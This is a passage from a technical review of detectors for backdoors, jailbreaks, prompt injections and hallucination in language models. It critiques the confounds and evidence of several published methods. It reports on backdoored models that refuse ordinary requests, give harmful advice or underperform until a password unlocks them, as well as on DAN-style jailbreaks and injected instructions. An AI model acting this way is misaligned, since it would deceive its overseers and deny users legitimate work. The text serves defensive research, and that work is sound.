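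A model's activations may still distinguish harmful from legitimate requests about the same topic when a probe trained on broad data does so poorly. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on a broad contrast between harmful and everyday requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, each pair about the same topic. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. Thresholds set on the broad data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried it, much as it does in the worked example.

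### Confounds particular to each failure

Each failure brings its own unwanted differences between positive and negative examples, and each difference needs its own control.

| Failure | Unwanted difference | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor activation | The words of the trigger | The same prompts in a copy of the model without the backdoor, and near-miss triggers |
| Jailbreak compliance | The template or suffix | Harmless requests in the same template, and harmful ones that the model refuses |
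| Hallucination | The style and length of false answers supplied by the dataset | Answers that the model writes itself, compared at equal length |

For backdoors, a probe can separate the two sets by detecting the trigger's words, and it could do so even in a model with no backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues guard against this by comparing altered and unaltered copies of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) illustrates this problem in a model with backdoors that switch its output to French or German. Single sparse autoencoder features picked out prompts containing either trigger almost perfectly, but many had little effect on the model's behaviour. Steering with individual features produced German at most 1% of the time.

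Near-miss triggers test how specific a detector is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter. Other mentions of Harry Potter and obsessions with other fictional franchises also received unusually high anomaly scores. The true trigger still scored higher than the near misses in every model tested, so the score did not depend on the topic alone.

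For jailbreaks, researchers can vary the request and how it is presented separately. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does this by placing harmless goals, such as protecting films from piracy, inside the film-script stories that jailbreaks often use. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains a probe on the WildJailbreak dataset, which has harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and adversarial wording. A fair test would compare harmful and harmless requests within the adversarial half, because pooling all four categories can hide errors caused by the wording.

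Suffix attacks have the opposite problem if the request never changes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that one published set repeats a single request with different suffixes, so a detector could succeed by recognising the request. The study therefore built 850 prompts that combine different requests with one type of suffix, and also tested the requests without the suffix. None of these controls isolates compliance, which would require comparing requests the model obeyed with requests it refused.

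Many hallucination datasets supply both a correct and a false answer for the model to read. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested how well a classifier could tell the two apart from the text alone. The classifier's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In HaluEval, people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the false ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that HaluEval's correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and that always choosing the shorter answer is right 95.9% of the time. That study dropped HaluEval and kept other benchmarks in which each false answer is a minimal edit of the true one.

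Minimal edits solve the length problem, but they may not resemble the errors a model makes itself. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of error in news summaries. It used F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. A probe trained on errors that people had inserted scored 0.86 on similar errors and 0.66 on the model's own. A probe trained on the model's own errors scored 0.17 on the inserted ones. Probes transferred much better in two other tasks, where the researchers had edited the source material instead of the answers, so the way an error is inserted makes a large difference to transfer.

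Letting the model write its own answers avoids this. *CHORD* (2026) has the model answer TruthfulQA questions itself and uses the supplied false answers only for grading. Answer length is still a confound. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of length often matched or beat elaborate hallucination detectors. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided answers into four length bands, and its detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in each, so length does not explain the detector's success.

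Confounds create a shared signal only where they overlap. A French-language trigger and a human writing style have little in common, so a probe that learned one would not transfer to data containing the other. Length is more likely to create a shared signal, because suffixes, most triggers and HaluEval's false answers all add tokens. The multitrait-multimethod design cannot detect this confound if every kind of data shares it.

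### Whether unusualness is a useful warning

Detecting unusualness may still be useful in practice. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Trust The Typical* with a detector that is trained only on safe text and flags any prompt that differs enough from it. They report state-of-the-art results on 18 benchmarks covering jailbreaks, toxicity and needless refusals, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models.

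How useful such a warning is depends on what happens to the prompts it flags. Suppose a million prompts include 100 failures, all of them unusual, and 10,000 unusual but harmless prompts. A detector that flags everything unusual catches every failure, but only about 1% of its alarms are correct. It would work poorly for blocking prompts automatically but well as a first filter, because a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only 10,100 prompts instead of a million.

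Kale and Vishwanath found that a shortcut can do little harm when a probe is used as an alarm. They set each probe's threshold to flag only 1% of an application's normal tool outputs, which was strict enough to leave most clean twins unflagged. In new applications, the standard probe then caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe trained with matched negatives caught 74%. Training with matched negatives had made the probe a better test of what the activations represent, but it did not improve detection in that setting.

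Unusualness could also be a cause of failure. If safety training consists mostly of ordinary requests, a model may not have learned to refuse harmful requests that are strangely worded. Matched negatives would then remove part of the explanation along with the confound. Researchers could test this by rewording each request to be more or less strange, without changing what it asks for, and measuring how often the model fails. Hallucination would be the hardest of the three failures to explain this way, because plainly worded questions can cause it.

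## Detectors that apply one method to several failures

Three published systems, LLMScan, AbnorDetector and microsaccade-inspired probing, each use one method to detect false statements, jailbreaks and backdoors. In each, researchers turn every prompt into a list of numbers that describes how the model processed it, then train a classifier on lists they have labelled normal or abnormal. All three do well on most of their tests, and their developers present them as general detectors of misbehaviour.

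### LLMScan

Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *LLMScan*, measure how much a model's processing changes when they interfere with it. They start with the prompt, replacing one token at a time with a dash. Each time, they compare the model's attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, with the scores for the intact prompt. The distance between the two sets of scores is the token's effect. Because prompts differ in length, the team reduces the token effects to five statistics: the mean, standard deviation, range, skewness and kurtosis. (The last two describe how lopsided a distribution is and how heavy its tails are.)

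They then restore the prompt and skip one layer at a time, feeding the output of the layer before it straight into the layer after it. A layer's effect is the change this makes to the model's raw score for the first token of its answer:

effect of layer ℓ = score with all layers − score without layer ℓ

A model with 32 layers has 32 of these effects, which together with the five token statistics make 37 numbers for each prompt. One small neural network classifies the token statistics, another classifies the layer effects, and the detector averages their log probabilities. Zhang and colleagues train on 70% of the data and test on the rest, with separate training for each kind of misbehaviour. Even for lies alone, their 20 results come from 20 detectors, one for each pairing of five datasets with four models.

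The 2025 version of the paper reports average AUROCs above 0.98 for lies, jailbreaks, toxic replies and backdoors. But in every task, the prompts meant to cause the failure contain wording that the normal prompts lack, and a detector could do well by recognizing that wording. To produce lies, the team put an instruction such as "Answer the following question with a lie" before a trivia question, and compared this with the question alone. To produce toxic replies, they asked for something toxic. The jailbreak prompts disguise a harmful request, and the backdoor prompts add a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", to a harmful request.

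The original 2024 version tested social bias instead of backdoors, using multiple-choice questions about people. The detectors' AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.78. The method did worst on this task, the only one whose prompts contained no instruction, attack or trigger that could reveal the failure, though bias may just leave a fainter trace than lying does.

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the layer effects for several failures. When a model answered truthfully, a few layers had very large effects, but when it lied, the effects were more even across layers. The effects varied more in jailbreaks than in refusals. Under a backdoor attack, only a few layers stood out. If these descriptions are right, a score based on how much the layer effects vary would rise for jailbreaks and fall for lies. This is only weak evidence against a common score, because the team described the plots but did not test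 the difference, and lies in Llama-3.1 did not follow the pattern.

The useful features also differed between tasks. For jailbreaks, average accuracy was 0.95 with token statistics alone and 0.96 with layer effects alone. For toxic replies in the three Llama models, accuracy was only 0.61 to 0.74 with token statistics, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 with layer effects.

### AbnorDetector

AbnorDetector, a framework by Zhou and colleagues, reads a model's activations without changing them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The team first ranks these parts by how differently they respond to normal and abnormal prompts. For each part, they compute an average vector for each set of prompts and take the cosine between the two. They keep the parts with the lowest cosines.

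This ranking can miss differences between normal prompts and jailbreaks because a cosine ignores size. Suppose a part has two neurons (single entries in its output), which are active for 20% and 10% of normal prompts and for 40% and 20% of jailbreaks. The cosine between (0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2) is 1, so the part ranks last even though each neuron is active twice as often for jailbreaks.

The second step turns each prompt into features. The full version of AbnorDetector uses every activation value in the chosen parts. The lighter version only counts how many values in each part exceed a threshold, such as 0.2. Choosing half the parts of a 32-layer model gives 32 counts per prompt.

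A five-layer neural network then classifies the features. Zhou and colleagues rank the parts and train a network separately for each failure, so the three detectors may use different parts of the model. Comparing the three lists of chosen parts would have been an easy first test of overlap, but the paper does not include this comparison.

The paper's headline figures are for the lighter version. The table gives each version's average accuracy over four models. For these figures, the lighter version used half the parts and the full version used a quarter.

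| | Lighter version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 98.54% | 99.35% |
| Backdoors | 94.73% | 99.81% |
| Hallucination, three datasets | 83.42% | 88.69% |
| Hallucination, TruthfulQA only | 56.01% | 67.90% |

On Llama-2-7B, the lighter version scored 93.2% on HaluEval and 97.9% on Drowzee, a set of questions built from sources such as Wikipedia. On TruthfulQA it scored 50.4%, barely better than guessing, which would score 50% because half the answers are correct. The average of 83.42% therefore obscures the near-failure on TruthfulQA.

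Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because HaluEval and Drowzee supply background facts with each question, while TruthfulQA does not. In the first two, a false answer therefore contradicts text in the prompt. If this explanation is right, the detector mainly picks up conflicts within the text, rather than cases where a model invents an answer because it lacks the knowledge. Answer length may also contribute, since HaluEval's correct answers are usually shorter.

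For all three datasets, the team appended a correct or false answer from the dataset to each question and recorded the model's activations as it read the answer. The jailbreak and backdoor detectors use only the prompt, before the model replies. So the same features describe a model reading answers it did not write in the three datasets, and a model preparing its own reply in jailbreak and backdoor detection.

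The jailbreak training set contained 400 everyday requests from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and 100 prompts from each of four attack sources. None of the normal examples was a plainly worded harmful request, so topic and wording remain confounds. One of the attacks uses a fixed template, and Zhou and colleagues say the classifier detected that attack at a high rate because it had learned the template.

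Compared with everyday requests, jailbreaks made some parts of the model more active and others less active. In the comparison that motivated the method, jailbreaks activated 13.2 times as many neurons as everyday requests in one attention part, while everyday requests activated up to 11.6 times as many as jailbreaks in another. The classifier has to learn this pattern from labelled examples, and another failure may not share it.

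The backdoor test used two triggers, "BadMagic" and "Discussing OpenAI", in models the team had altered to respond to them. The classifier was trained on the same prompts used to plant the backdoors, so its training data included both triggers. The 94.73% therefore does not measure how well it would detect a trigger missing from its training data, which is what most defenders would face.

Zhou and colleagues ran one transfer test. They ran the lighter jailbreak detector for Llama-2-7B on 200 prompts from MASTERKEY, an attack method absent from the detector's training data, and it flagged 92% of them. The detector can therefore transfer from some jailbreaks to others, but they did not test it on hallucinations or triggered prompts.

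### Microsaccade-inspired probing

LLMScan is slow because it reruns the model once for each token and once for each layer. A 30-token prompt in a 32-layer model needs 62 extra runs, and scanning a prompt of that length on Llama-2-7B took 3.8 seconds. Melo and colleagues use a single intervention instead. They named their method after microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements people make while looking at a fixed point.

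The method interferes with positional encodings, the signals that tell a model where each token stands in the text. Melo and colleagues add a pattern of sine and cosine waves to the vectors at the model's input. For the token at position *p*, the pattern's entries come in pairs:

sin(*p* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*)) and cos(*p* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

Here *d* is the length of the vector and *i* numbers the pairs, starting from 0. The first pair is (0.84, 0.54) for the token at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2. Later pairs change more slowly from one position to the next.

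The team runs the model once normally and once with the added waves, then measures how far the next-token probabilities and the attention scores have moved. The probabilities give one number, and the attention scores give one for each attention head (each layer has several heads, which compute separate sets of scores). Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so each prompt yields 673 numbers. A small neural network, trained on 80% of a dataset, classifies these numbers. The network needs labelled examples of each failure, although Melo and colleagues describe the method as needing no task-specific supervision.

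The table shows the range of AUROCs across the datasets for each task.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (3 datasets) | 0.87–0.98 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.64–0.99 |
| Jailbreaks (3 datasets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backdoors (3 datasets) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Toxic text (2 datasets) | 0.81–0.87 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.84–0.91 |

Melo and colleagues' method had a higher AUROC than LLMScan in 31 of 33 comparisons, but they used a reduced form of LLMScan that skipped only one to three layers per model. All but one of their own accuracy figures are multiples of 2%, which suggests test sets of about 50 examples, so differences of a few points mean little.

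A detector that scores perfectly on every jailbreak dataset may be using a shortcut, and prompt length is a plausible one. The change in a head's attention is the square root of the sum of squared changes over all tokens. If the waves change each token's attention by the same amount *c*, a prompt of *n* tokens scores *c*√*n*. A 100-token jailbreak would then score twice as high as a 25-token request, even if the model processed both the same way. Dividing by √*n* would remove this effect.

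The datasets offer other shortcuts. In two of the jailbreak sets, the normal examples include harmless requests, such as one about setting up a community garden. One backdoor set consists of reasoning that reveals its label. A normal example states that the year is 2023 and that the writer is still in training, while an abnormal one states that the year is 2024 and that the writer should insert a security flaw. The false statements are ready-made sentences, such as one that places Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, in the United States, so the model reads the error rather than making it, as with AbnorDetector.

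A more basic problem with the backdoor results is that Melo and colleagues list three standard models, used without fine-tuning, and don't mention planting backdoors in any copies. If they used only those models, "BadMagic" was just a strange word with no hidden behaviour to activate, and the detectors reached AUROCs of 0.95 or more by recognising the triggers alone.

Replacing the waves with random noise lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.93–0.97 to 0.89–0.93. The team concludes that the important information lies in the positional signal. But they added the noise to the positional signal too, so the comparison cannot show that disturbing another part of the input would have worked less well.

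For each attention head in Llama-3.2-3B, Melo and colleagues calculated how far apart the normal and abnormal examples were, relative to their spread. They mapped the results separately for false statements, jailbreaks, toxic text and backdoors, and reported areas of high separation in the mid-to-late layers of all four maps. The failures might therefore disturb the same heads. But many kinds of detectors work best in those layers, and the team did not correlate the maps head by head. Even a strong correlation could come from prompt length, which affects every head.

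### One method, separate detectors

The developers can reasonably call these methods unified. Without them, an operator would need several unrelated systems to cover several kinds of misbehaviour. With LLMScan, the operator scans a prompt once and passes the same 37 numbers to a separate small classifier for each failure. Zhou and colleagues regard separate classifiers as an advantage, because each can adapt to the patterns of its own failure. The extra classifiers also take very little compute. Once the activations are available, the lighter AbnorDetector checks 1,000 prompts in 0.03 seconds.

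Melo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models already encode the evidence needed to flag their own failures. But they call their method's generality "potential" until someone tests it on other failures, such as bias.

These results establish a common method, the weakest of the five claims. None of the three teams tested a classifier trained on one failure on a different one, so transfer between failures is untested. They did not fix one score in advance and check that it rose for every failure, or correlate measures of different failures to look for a common factor. Nor did they try to make the failures rarer by changing the activations. (LLMScan's developers call their measurements causal, but skipping a layer shows only that the layer affects the answer. It does not show that one dimension controls several kinds of misbehaviour.)

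The missing transfer test would be easy to run with LLMScan, because its lists have the same format for every failure. Zhang and colleagues could apply their jailbreak detector to triggered prompts without collecting new data. AbnorDetector would first need one set of parts for all three failures. A high score would still be hard to interpret, because LLMScan's jailbreaks and triggered prompts are all harmful requests with strange wording, while the normal examples for both are harmful requests with plain wording. The test would also need normal examples with similarly strange wording.

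For now, an operator who wants to cover all three failures has to run all three classifiers and respond to an alarm from any of them. If each wrongly flags 2% of normal prompts, together they may flag up to 6%.

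## One anomaly score tested on backdoors, jailbreaks and hallucination

LLMScan, AbnorDetector and microsaccade-inspired probing all learn from labelled failures. An anomaly detector learns only from normal prompts and flags any prompt that the model processes differently enough from them. This gives a fairer test of a common score, because researchers fix the score before testing it on any failures. Min and colleagues built such a detector, layerwise convergence fingerprinting (LCF), and tested it on backdoors, jailbreaks, prompt injections and hallucination. It worked well on most of the attacks but barely worked on hallucination.

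### From layer changes to one number

LCF reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It starts from the change in the activation between adjacent layers:

δₗ = *h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ

Min and colleagues run 200 clean prompts through the model and record the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of every entry in δₗ. A new prompt's score at layer *l* is the length of its standardised difference from that mean:

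*s*ₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ) / σₗ‖

Suppose δₗ has only two entries, which average (2, 1) on clean prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A prompt with a change of (3, 1.5) differs from the average by (1, 0.5), which becomes (1, 5) after dividing by the standard deviations. Its score is √(1² + 5²) = 5.1. The second entry contributes most to the score because it hardly varies on clean prompts, so even a small deviation there is unusual.

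Ganguly and colleagues measured how far toxic texts lay from the average safe text. Scaling this distance to account for the variation among safe texts raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.944.

LCF then standardises each layer's score against the clean prompts, which gives one number *z*ₗ per layer, and combines the layers:

*D* = √[(*z* − *z̄*)ᵀ*P*(*z* − *z̄*)]

Here *z̄* is the clean average and *P* is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer scores. *P* makes *D* depend on the pattern of scores across layers as well as their size. If two layers' scores correlate at 0.9 on clean prompts, a prompt that scores 2 on both has a *D* of 2.1, because those layers usually rise together. A prompt that scores 2 on one and −2 on the other has a *D* of 8.9.

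Finally, the team sets the threshold so that about 10% of clean prompts should exceed it.

### Results on three kinds of attack

Min and colleagues tested backdoors in four models, with seven kinds of trigger and two hidden behaviours (an insult and a needless refusal), for a total of 56 combinations. Without a defence, the triggers' average success rate was at least 97% in every model. When LCF blocked the prompts it flagged, the average fell to 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. LCF also blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of clean prompts.

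Those averages leave out one backdoor in Llama-3 and one in Qwen2.5-14B, where the detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts. With them included, the averages are 9.4% and 6.8%. Min and colleagues excluded the two because the models misbehaved even without the trigger. That is reasonable in a test of hidden backdoors, but the two cases show a limit of anomaly detection. A detector learns to treat failure as normal if the model often fails on the prompts that define "normal".

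The jailbreak test used copies of the same models without backdoors. DAN ("do anything now") prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with an optimised suffix | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
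| Harmful requests with no jailbreak wording | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The fourth row is a control. On Llama-3, LCF flagged jailbreaks much more often than plainly worded harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged the plain requests almost as often as the jailbreaks, so a high score on that model is poor evidence that the safeguards are failing. The test also counted every jailbreak prompt as a positive, whether or not the model obeyed it. Because it included no harmless requests in jailbreak wording, unusual text is a possible explanation for the remaining difference between jailbreaks and plain requests.

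(Harmful content is easier to detect than the Llama-3 figure suggests. LLMScan, trained on labelled examples, separated the same plain requests from clean prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all four models.)

The prompt injection test used 100 email tasks and 100 questions about code, each in three versions: a clean one, one with an injected text instruction (such as to answer in cipher), and one with injected malicious code. LCF flagged every text injection on all four models. It also flagged every code injection in the emails, but in the code questions it caught only 43% of them on Llama-3 and 88% to 100% on the other three models. The false alarm rate ranged from 13% to 19%.

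In this test, the researchers used other emails or code questions as the clean calibration prompts, because calibration on general instructions did not carry over. *D* therefore measures distance from whatever set of prompts they choose as normal. They used the same formula for all three attacks but changed the threshold.

Injections also make prompts longer, so Min and colleagues checked whether longer injections raised the score more. Longer injections tended to raise it less, with correlations between added length and the rise in score ranging from −0.17 to −0.67 across all eight pairings of model and setting. The score therefore doesn't simply rise with added length, but adding any text at all might still raise it. Adding harmless text of the same length would have tested this. The team did not repeat the length check for backdoors or jailbreaks.

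### Where in the model the signal peaks

Min and colleagues also measured how well each layer's score worked alone. For backdoors, the best layer was in the last third of the model in 34 of the 56 combinations, in the middle third in 19 and in the first third in 3. For DAN prompts and suffixes, the largest deviations came in the first six layers. Deviations peaked slightly later for softer role-play, and around the middle of the model for plain harmful requests.

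The paper also places injections in the middle layers, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the pattern, because late layers dominated for text injections in four of the eight pairings of model and setting.

The different depths suggest that *D* combines different disturbances. Min and colleagues attribute the early peak to unusual tokens disrupting the first stages of processing, which also fits the idea that LCF detects some jailbreaks by their odd wording.

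But the depths do not rule out a common direction. LCF scores the change at each layer, while the activation accumulates all the changes so far. Suppose a jailbreak shifts the activation by (3, 0) at layer 2, a trigger shifts it by (3, 0) at layer 25, and the later layers leave both shifts unchanged. The scores would peak at layers 2 and 25, but by the last layer both prompts would deviate from normal by (3, 0), so a probe trained there on one failure would detect the other.

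### Hallucination and the spread across layers

To test hallucination, Min and colleagues gave three of the models the 817 multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA. They calibrated on other questions from the same benchmark, so a mismatch between datasets cannot explain the result.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 29.1% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
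| AUROC of *D* for wrong answers | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.475 |
| Average spread across layers, right answers | 0.666 | 0.678 | 0.806 |
| Average spread across layers, wrong answers | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.801 |
| *p*-value for the difference in spread | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 0.757 |

*D* was close to chance on all three models, and no single layer's score exceeded 0.62. Min and colleagues had expected this, because a question that leads to a false answer need not look unusual. They distinguish displacement, in which a prompt's layer scores move away from the clean average, from dispersion, in which the scores vary more from layer to layer but their average stays the same. With four layers, scores of (3, 3, 3, 3) would be displaced and scores of (3, −3, 3, −3) would be dispersed. They propose that attacks cause displacement and hallucination causes dispersion.

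The evidence for dispersion is thin. Wrong answers had clearly greater spread on Llama-3, possibly greater on Qwen2.5-7B and no greater on Gemma-2. The paper reports 1.73 times as much variance for wrong answers on Llama-3, but that figure averages only the eight of 32 layers where the difference was statistically significant. Across all layers, the average spread was just 13% higher. Nobody has yet built a detector from the spread and measured its AUROC.

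As further support, Min and colleagues divided the questions into quarters by *D*, their displacement score. Qwen2.5-7B answered 48.0% correctly in the lowest quarter and 30.2% in the highest, but because *D* measures displacement, this is a sign of weak displacement. On Gemma-2, the highest quarter had the best accuracy.

The distinction is also not clear-cut, because *D* takes account of how layers normally vary together. A dispersed pattern can therefore raise it sharply, as it did for the prompt with scores of 2 and −2. If wrong answers scattered the layer scores in a way that was rare on clean prompts, *D* should have been higher for those answers. Its near-chance AUROC suggests that the extra spread is small or resembles ordinary variation.

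Two features of the test may have hidden a stronger signal. The models got most of the questions wrong, and the paper does not describe removing those questions from the calibration set, so the examples used to define normal behavior may have been mostly failures. LCF also measures only what happens before the model starts its answer. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids both problems by measuring distance at every token of the answer and using only answers that meet a standard of correctness as the reference. LCF's failure therefore does not show that every distance-based score would fail on hallucination.

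### False answers with a cue in the prompt

If anomaly scores respond to cues in the prompt, they should detect false answers better when a cue triggers them. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to respond to such cues. The models answered as well as they could when a prompt contained one of 16 names, but used a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group.

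A standardised distance like LCF's had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, well above LCF's results on TruthfulQA. But the detector did slightly better when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828 and 0.750) than when it gave a wrong one (0.790 and 0.712). The detector was therefore detecting the name or the use of the rule, rather than the falsehood.

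The name probably contributed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced the set-up with two names, Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues added more names on Mistral, detection became harder, or no easier, on every task except modular addition. Results also varied greatly by subject. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was around 0.9 or higher for arithmetic but close to chance for city populations. No detector worked on every task in both models.

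### The same shape under two attacks

Another paper, *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026), looks for a common signature in the shape of many activations taken together. Its method, persistent homology, treats each prompt's activation as a point and links any two points closer than some distance. As that distance increases, separate groups merge, and loops of linked points form and later fill in. The method records the distance at which each of these changes happens.

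Fay and colleagues compared clean prompts with prompt injections in six models. In the injected sets, the points were generally further apart, so groups merged later, and there were fewer loops, which lasted longer. They call this topological compression because a few large structures replace many small ones. The name is slightly confusing, since the points themselves spread out. Most models showed the pattern at every layer examined, though it sometimes reversed at the last layer, and the number of loops in the largest model followed no consistent trend.

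A classifier using these measurements perfectly separated clean sets from injected ones. However, each example was a set of 4,096 activations, so the result does not show that the method can classify a single prompt. The shape of a set also depends on how varied its prompts are, so if injected tasks make the prompts more diverse, the points may spread out for that reason alone.

*Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports compression in two models with a backdoor that hides their abilities. The trigger, a password, unlocks the model's full performance, so the model underperforms without it. In Llama-3-8B, activations from prompts without the password had fewer loops, which also formed later, at all five layers examined. This matches the injection pattern and links compression to the underperformance rather than to the presence of an odd trigger. But adding the same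 password to every prompt also makes the prompts more alike, which could pull their activations together without any change in behaviour.

Mistral 7B did not follow the pattern consistently. Without the password, loops formed later at the first two layers examined but earlier at the last three. The evidence that both attacks leave the same signature therefore comes mainly from one model.

### Whether a distance can reveal a common dimension

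LCF meets the condition for a common score on three kinds of attack, because Min and colleagues fixed its formula without using labelled failures and the score rose for all three. The three supervised detectors did not achieve this. The result does not extend to hallucination, and it gives little evidence about whether the attacks share a dimension.

*s*ₗ keeps only the length of a deviation, so two failures that deviate from normal in different directions can get the same score. *D* then merges the layers, which also discards which layers the deviation occurred in. Topological measurements discard direction too, since moving or rotating the whole set of points doesn't change them.

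A common score can be computed without the protected model. Ganguly and colleagues compute theirs with three separate text encoders, and it rises for toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks. This shows that those threats have something in common as text, but not whether they have similar effects inside the model that receives them.

A distance can also miss a real shift along a single dimension. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent entries. On clean prompts, *s*ₗ averages about √4,096 = 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If a failure shifted one entry by 10 of its own standard deviations, *s*ₗ would rise only to √(4,096 + 100) = 64.8, about one standard deviation above the clean average. A probe using only that entry would separate the failures from clean prompts almost perfectly. So the near-chance result on TruthfulQA is evidence against a broad disturbance before the model answers,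 but hallucination and the attacks could still share a shift along one direction.

Some refinements make distances more informative but don't solve this problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes one that measures a prompt's distance from a broad collection of general text and subtracts it from the original distance, which should reduce the effect of rarity alone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a score based on angles generally detected backdoors better than one based on length. But two activations can make the same angle with a normal one and still point in different directions.

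A detector in *PARALLAX* keeps the information that LCF discards by passing the differences between layers to a probe as whole vectors. The probe can then learn which directions matter for hallucination.

Min and colleagues could do something similar with little extra work. They would run jailbreaks, triggered prompts and harmless prompts with equally odd wording through the same backdoored model. At each layer, they would average the standardised changes for each attack, subtract the average for its matching harmless prompts, and take the cosine between the two attacks' results. A cosine well above what shuffled labels produce would be evidence of a shared direction, which no value of *D* can provide.

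## Whether each kind of failure is unified within itself

A dimension common to hallucination, jailbreaks and backdoors has to appear in each of them, and on more than one kind of data. Under the four-part model of probe scores (a general part, a part specific to the failure, a part specific to the data, and error), a failure whose probes correlate weakly across kinds of data can share little with the others. Suppose hallucination probes trained on different kinds of data correlate at 0.09, and jailbreak probes at 0.64. The general part can account for at most all of each correlation, so a hallucination probe and a jailbreak probe trained on different data can correlate at no more than √(0.09 × 0.64), or 0.24.

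### Features that recur across backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for sparse autoencoder features that several backdoors have in common. They ran about 100 triggered prompts per backdoor through a clean model and through a copy with the backdoor, then averaged the change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of (*z*ᵢ in the backdoored copy − *z*ᵢ in the clean model)

Researchers compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model, by listing the ten autoencoder features that changed most for each. One backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, one makes it print a fixed threatening sentence, and one is a password lock. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so three random lists of ten would almost never overlap.

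So far the evidence is only correlational, and fine-tuning on almost any small set of examples may shift the same few features. Δᵢ uses only triggered prompts, so it cannot distinguish a feature that changes only when the trigger appears from one that changes on every prompt. Fine-tuning a third copy of the model in the same way on harmless examples would help show which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

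Steering gives stronger evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each feature's direction from the activations on triggered prompts and measured how far the backdoor's success rate fell. The table shows the percentage reduction for four backdoors that the researchers had not used to choose the features.

| Held-out backdoor | F33881 | F25828 | F59906 | F40485 | F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
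| Wrong sentiment label (fine-tuned) | 96 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful advice for users in one country | 79 | 81 | 65 | 8 | 14 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 44 | 100 | 30 | 68 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment label (edited weights) | 42 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 22 |

Feature F33881 affects all four backdoors, but its effect ranges from 96% down to 42%. On the threatening-sentence backdoor, one of those used to choose the features, its effect was only 8%. The three fine-tuned backdoors rank in opposite orders by the effects of F25828 and F33881. If both features reflected one underlying switch, we would expect them to work best on the same backdoors. The pattern in the table looks more like Thomson's overlapping elements, with each backdoor using a different selection from a small pool.

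(The steering table has no column for random features, so it doesn't show how much of each reduction came from general disruption. The zeros suggest that disruption was limited, at least for some features.)

The reverse test, adding a feature to clean prompts to produce the bad behaviour, is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a generic direction built from yes-or-no questions about whether the model was misbehaving. Adding it produced the attacker's sentiment label on 100% of clean prompts, but removing it from triggered prompts reduced the two sentiment backdoors by only 1% and 4%. A sentiment task has few possible answers, so adding a strong direction may produce the target label without activating the backdoor.

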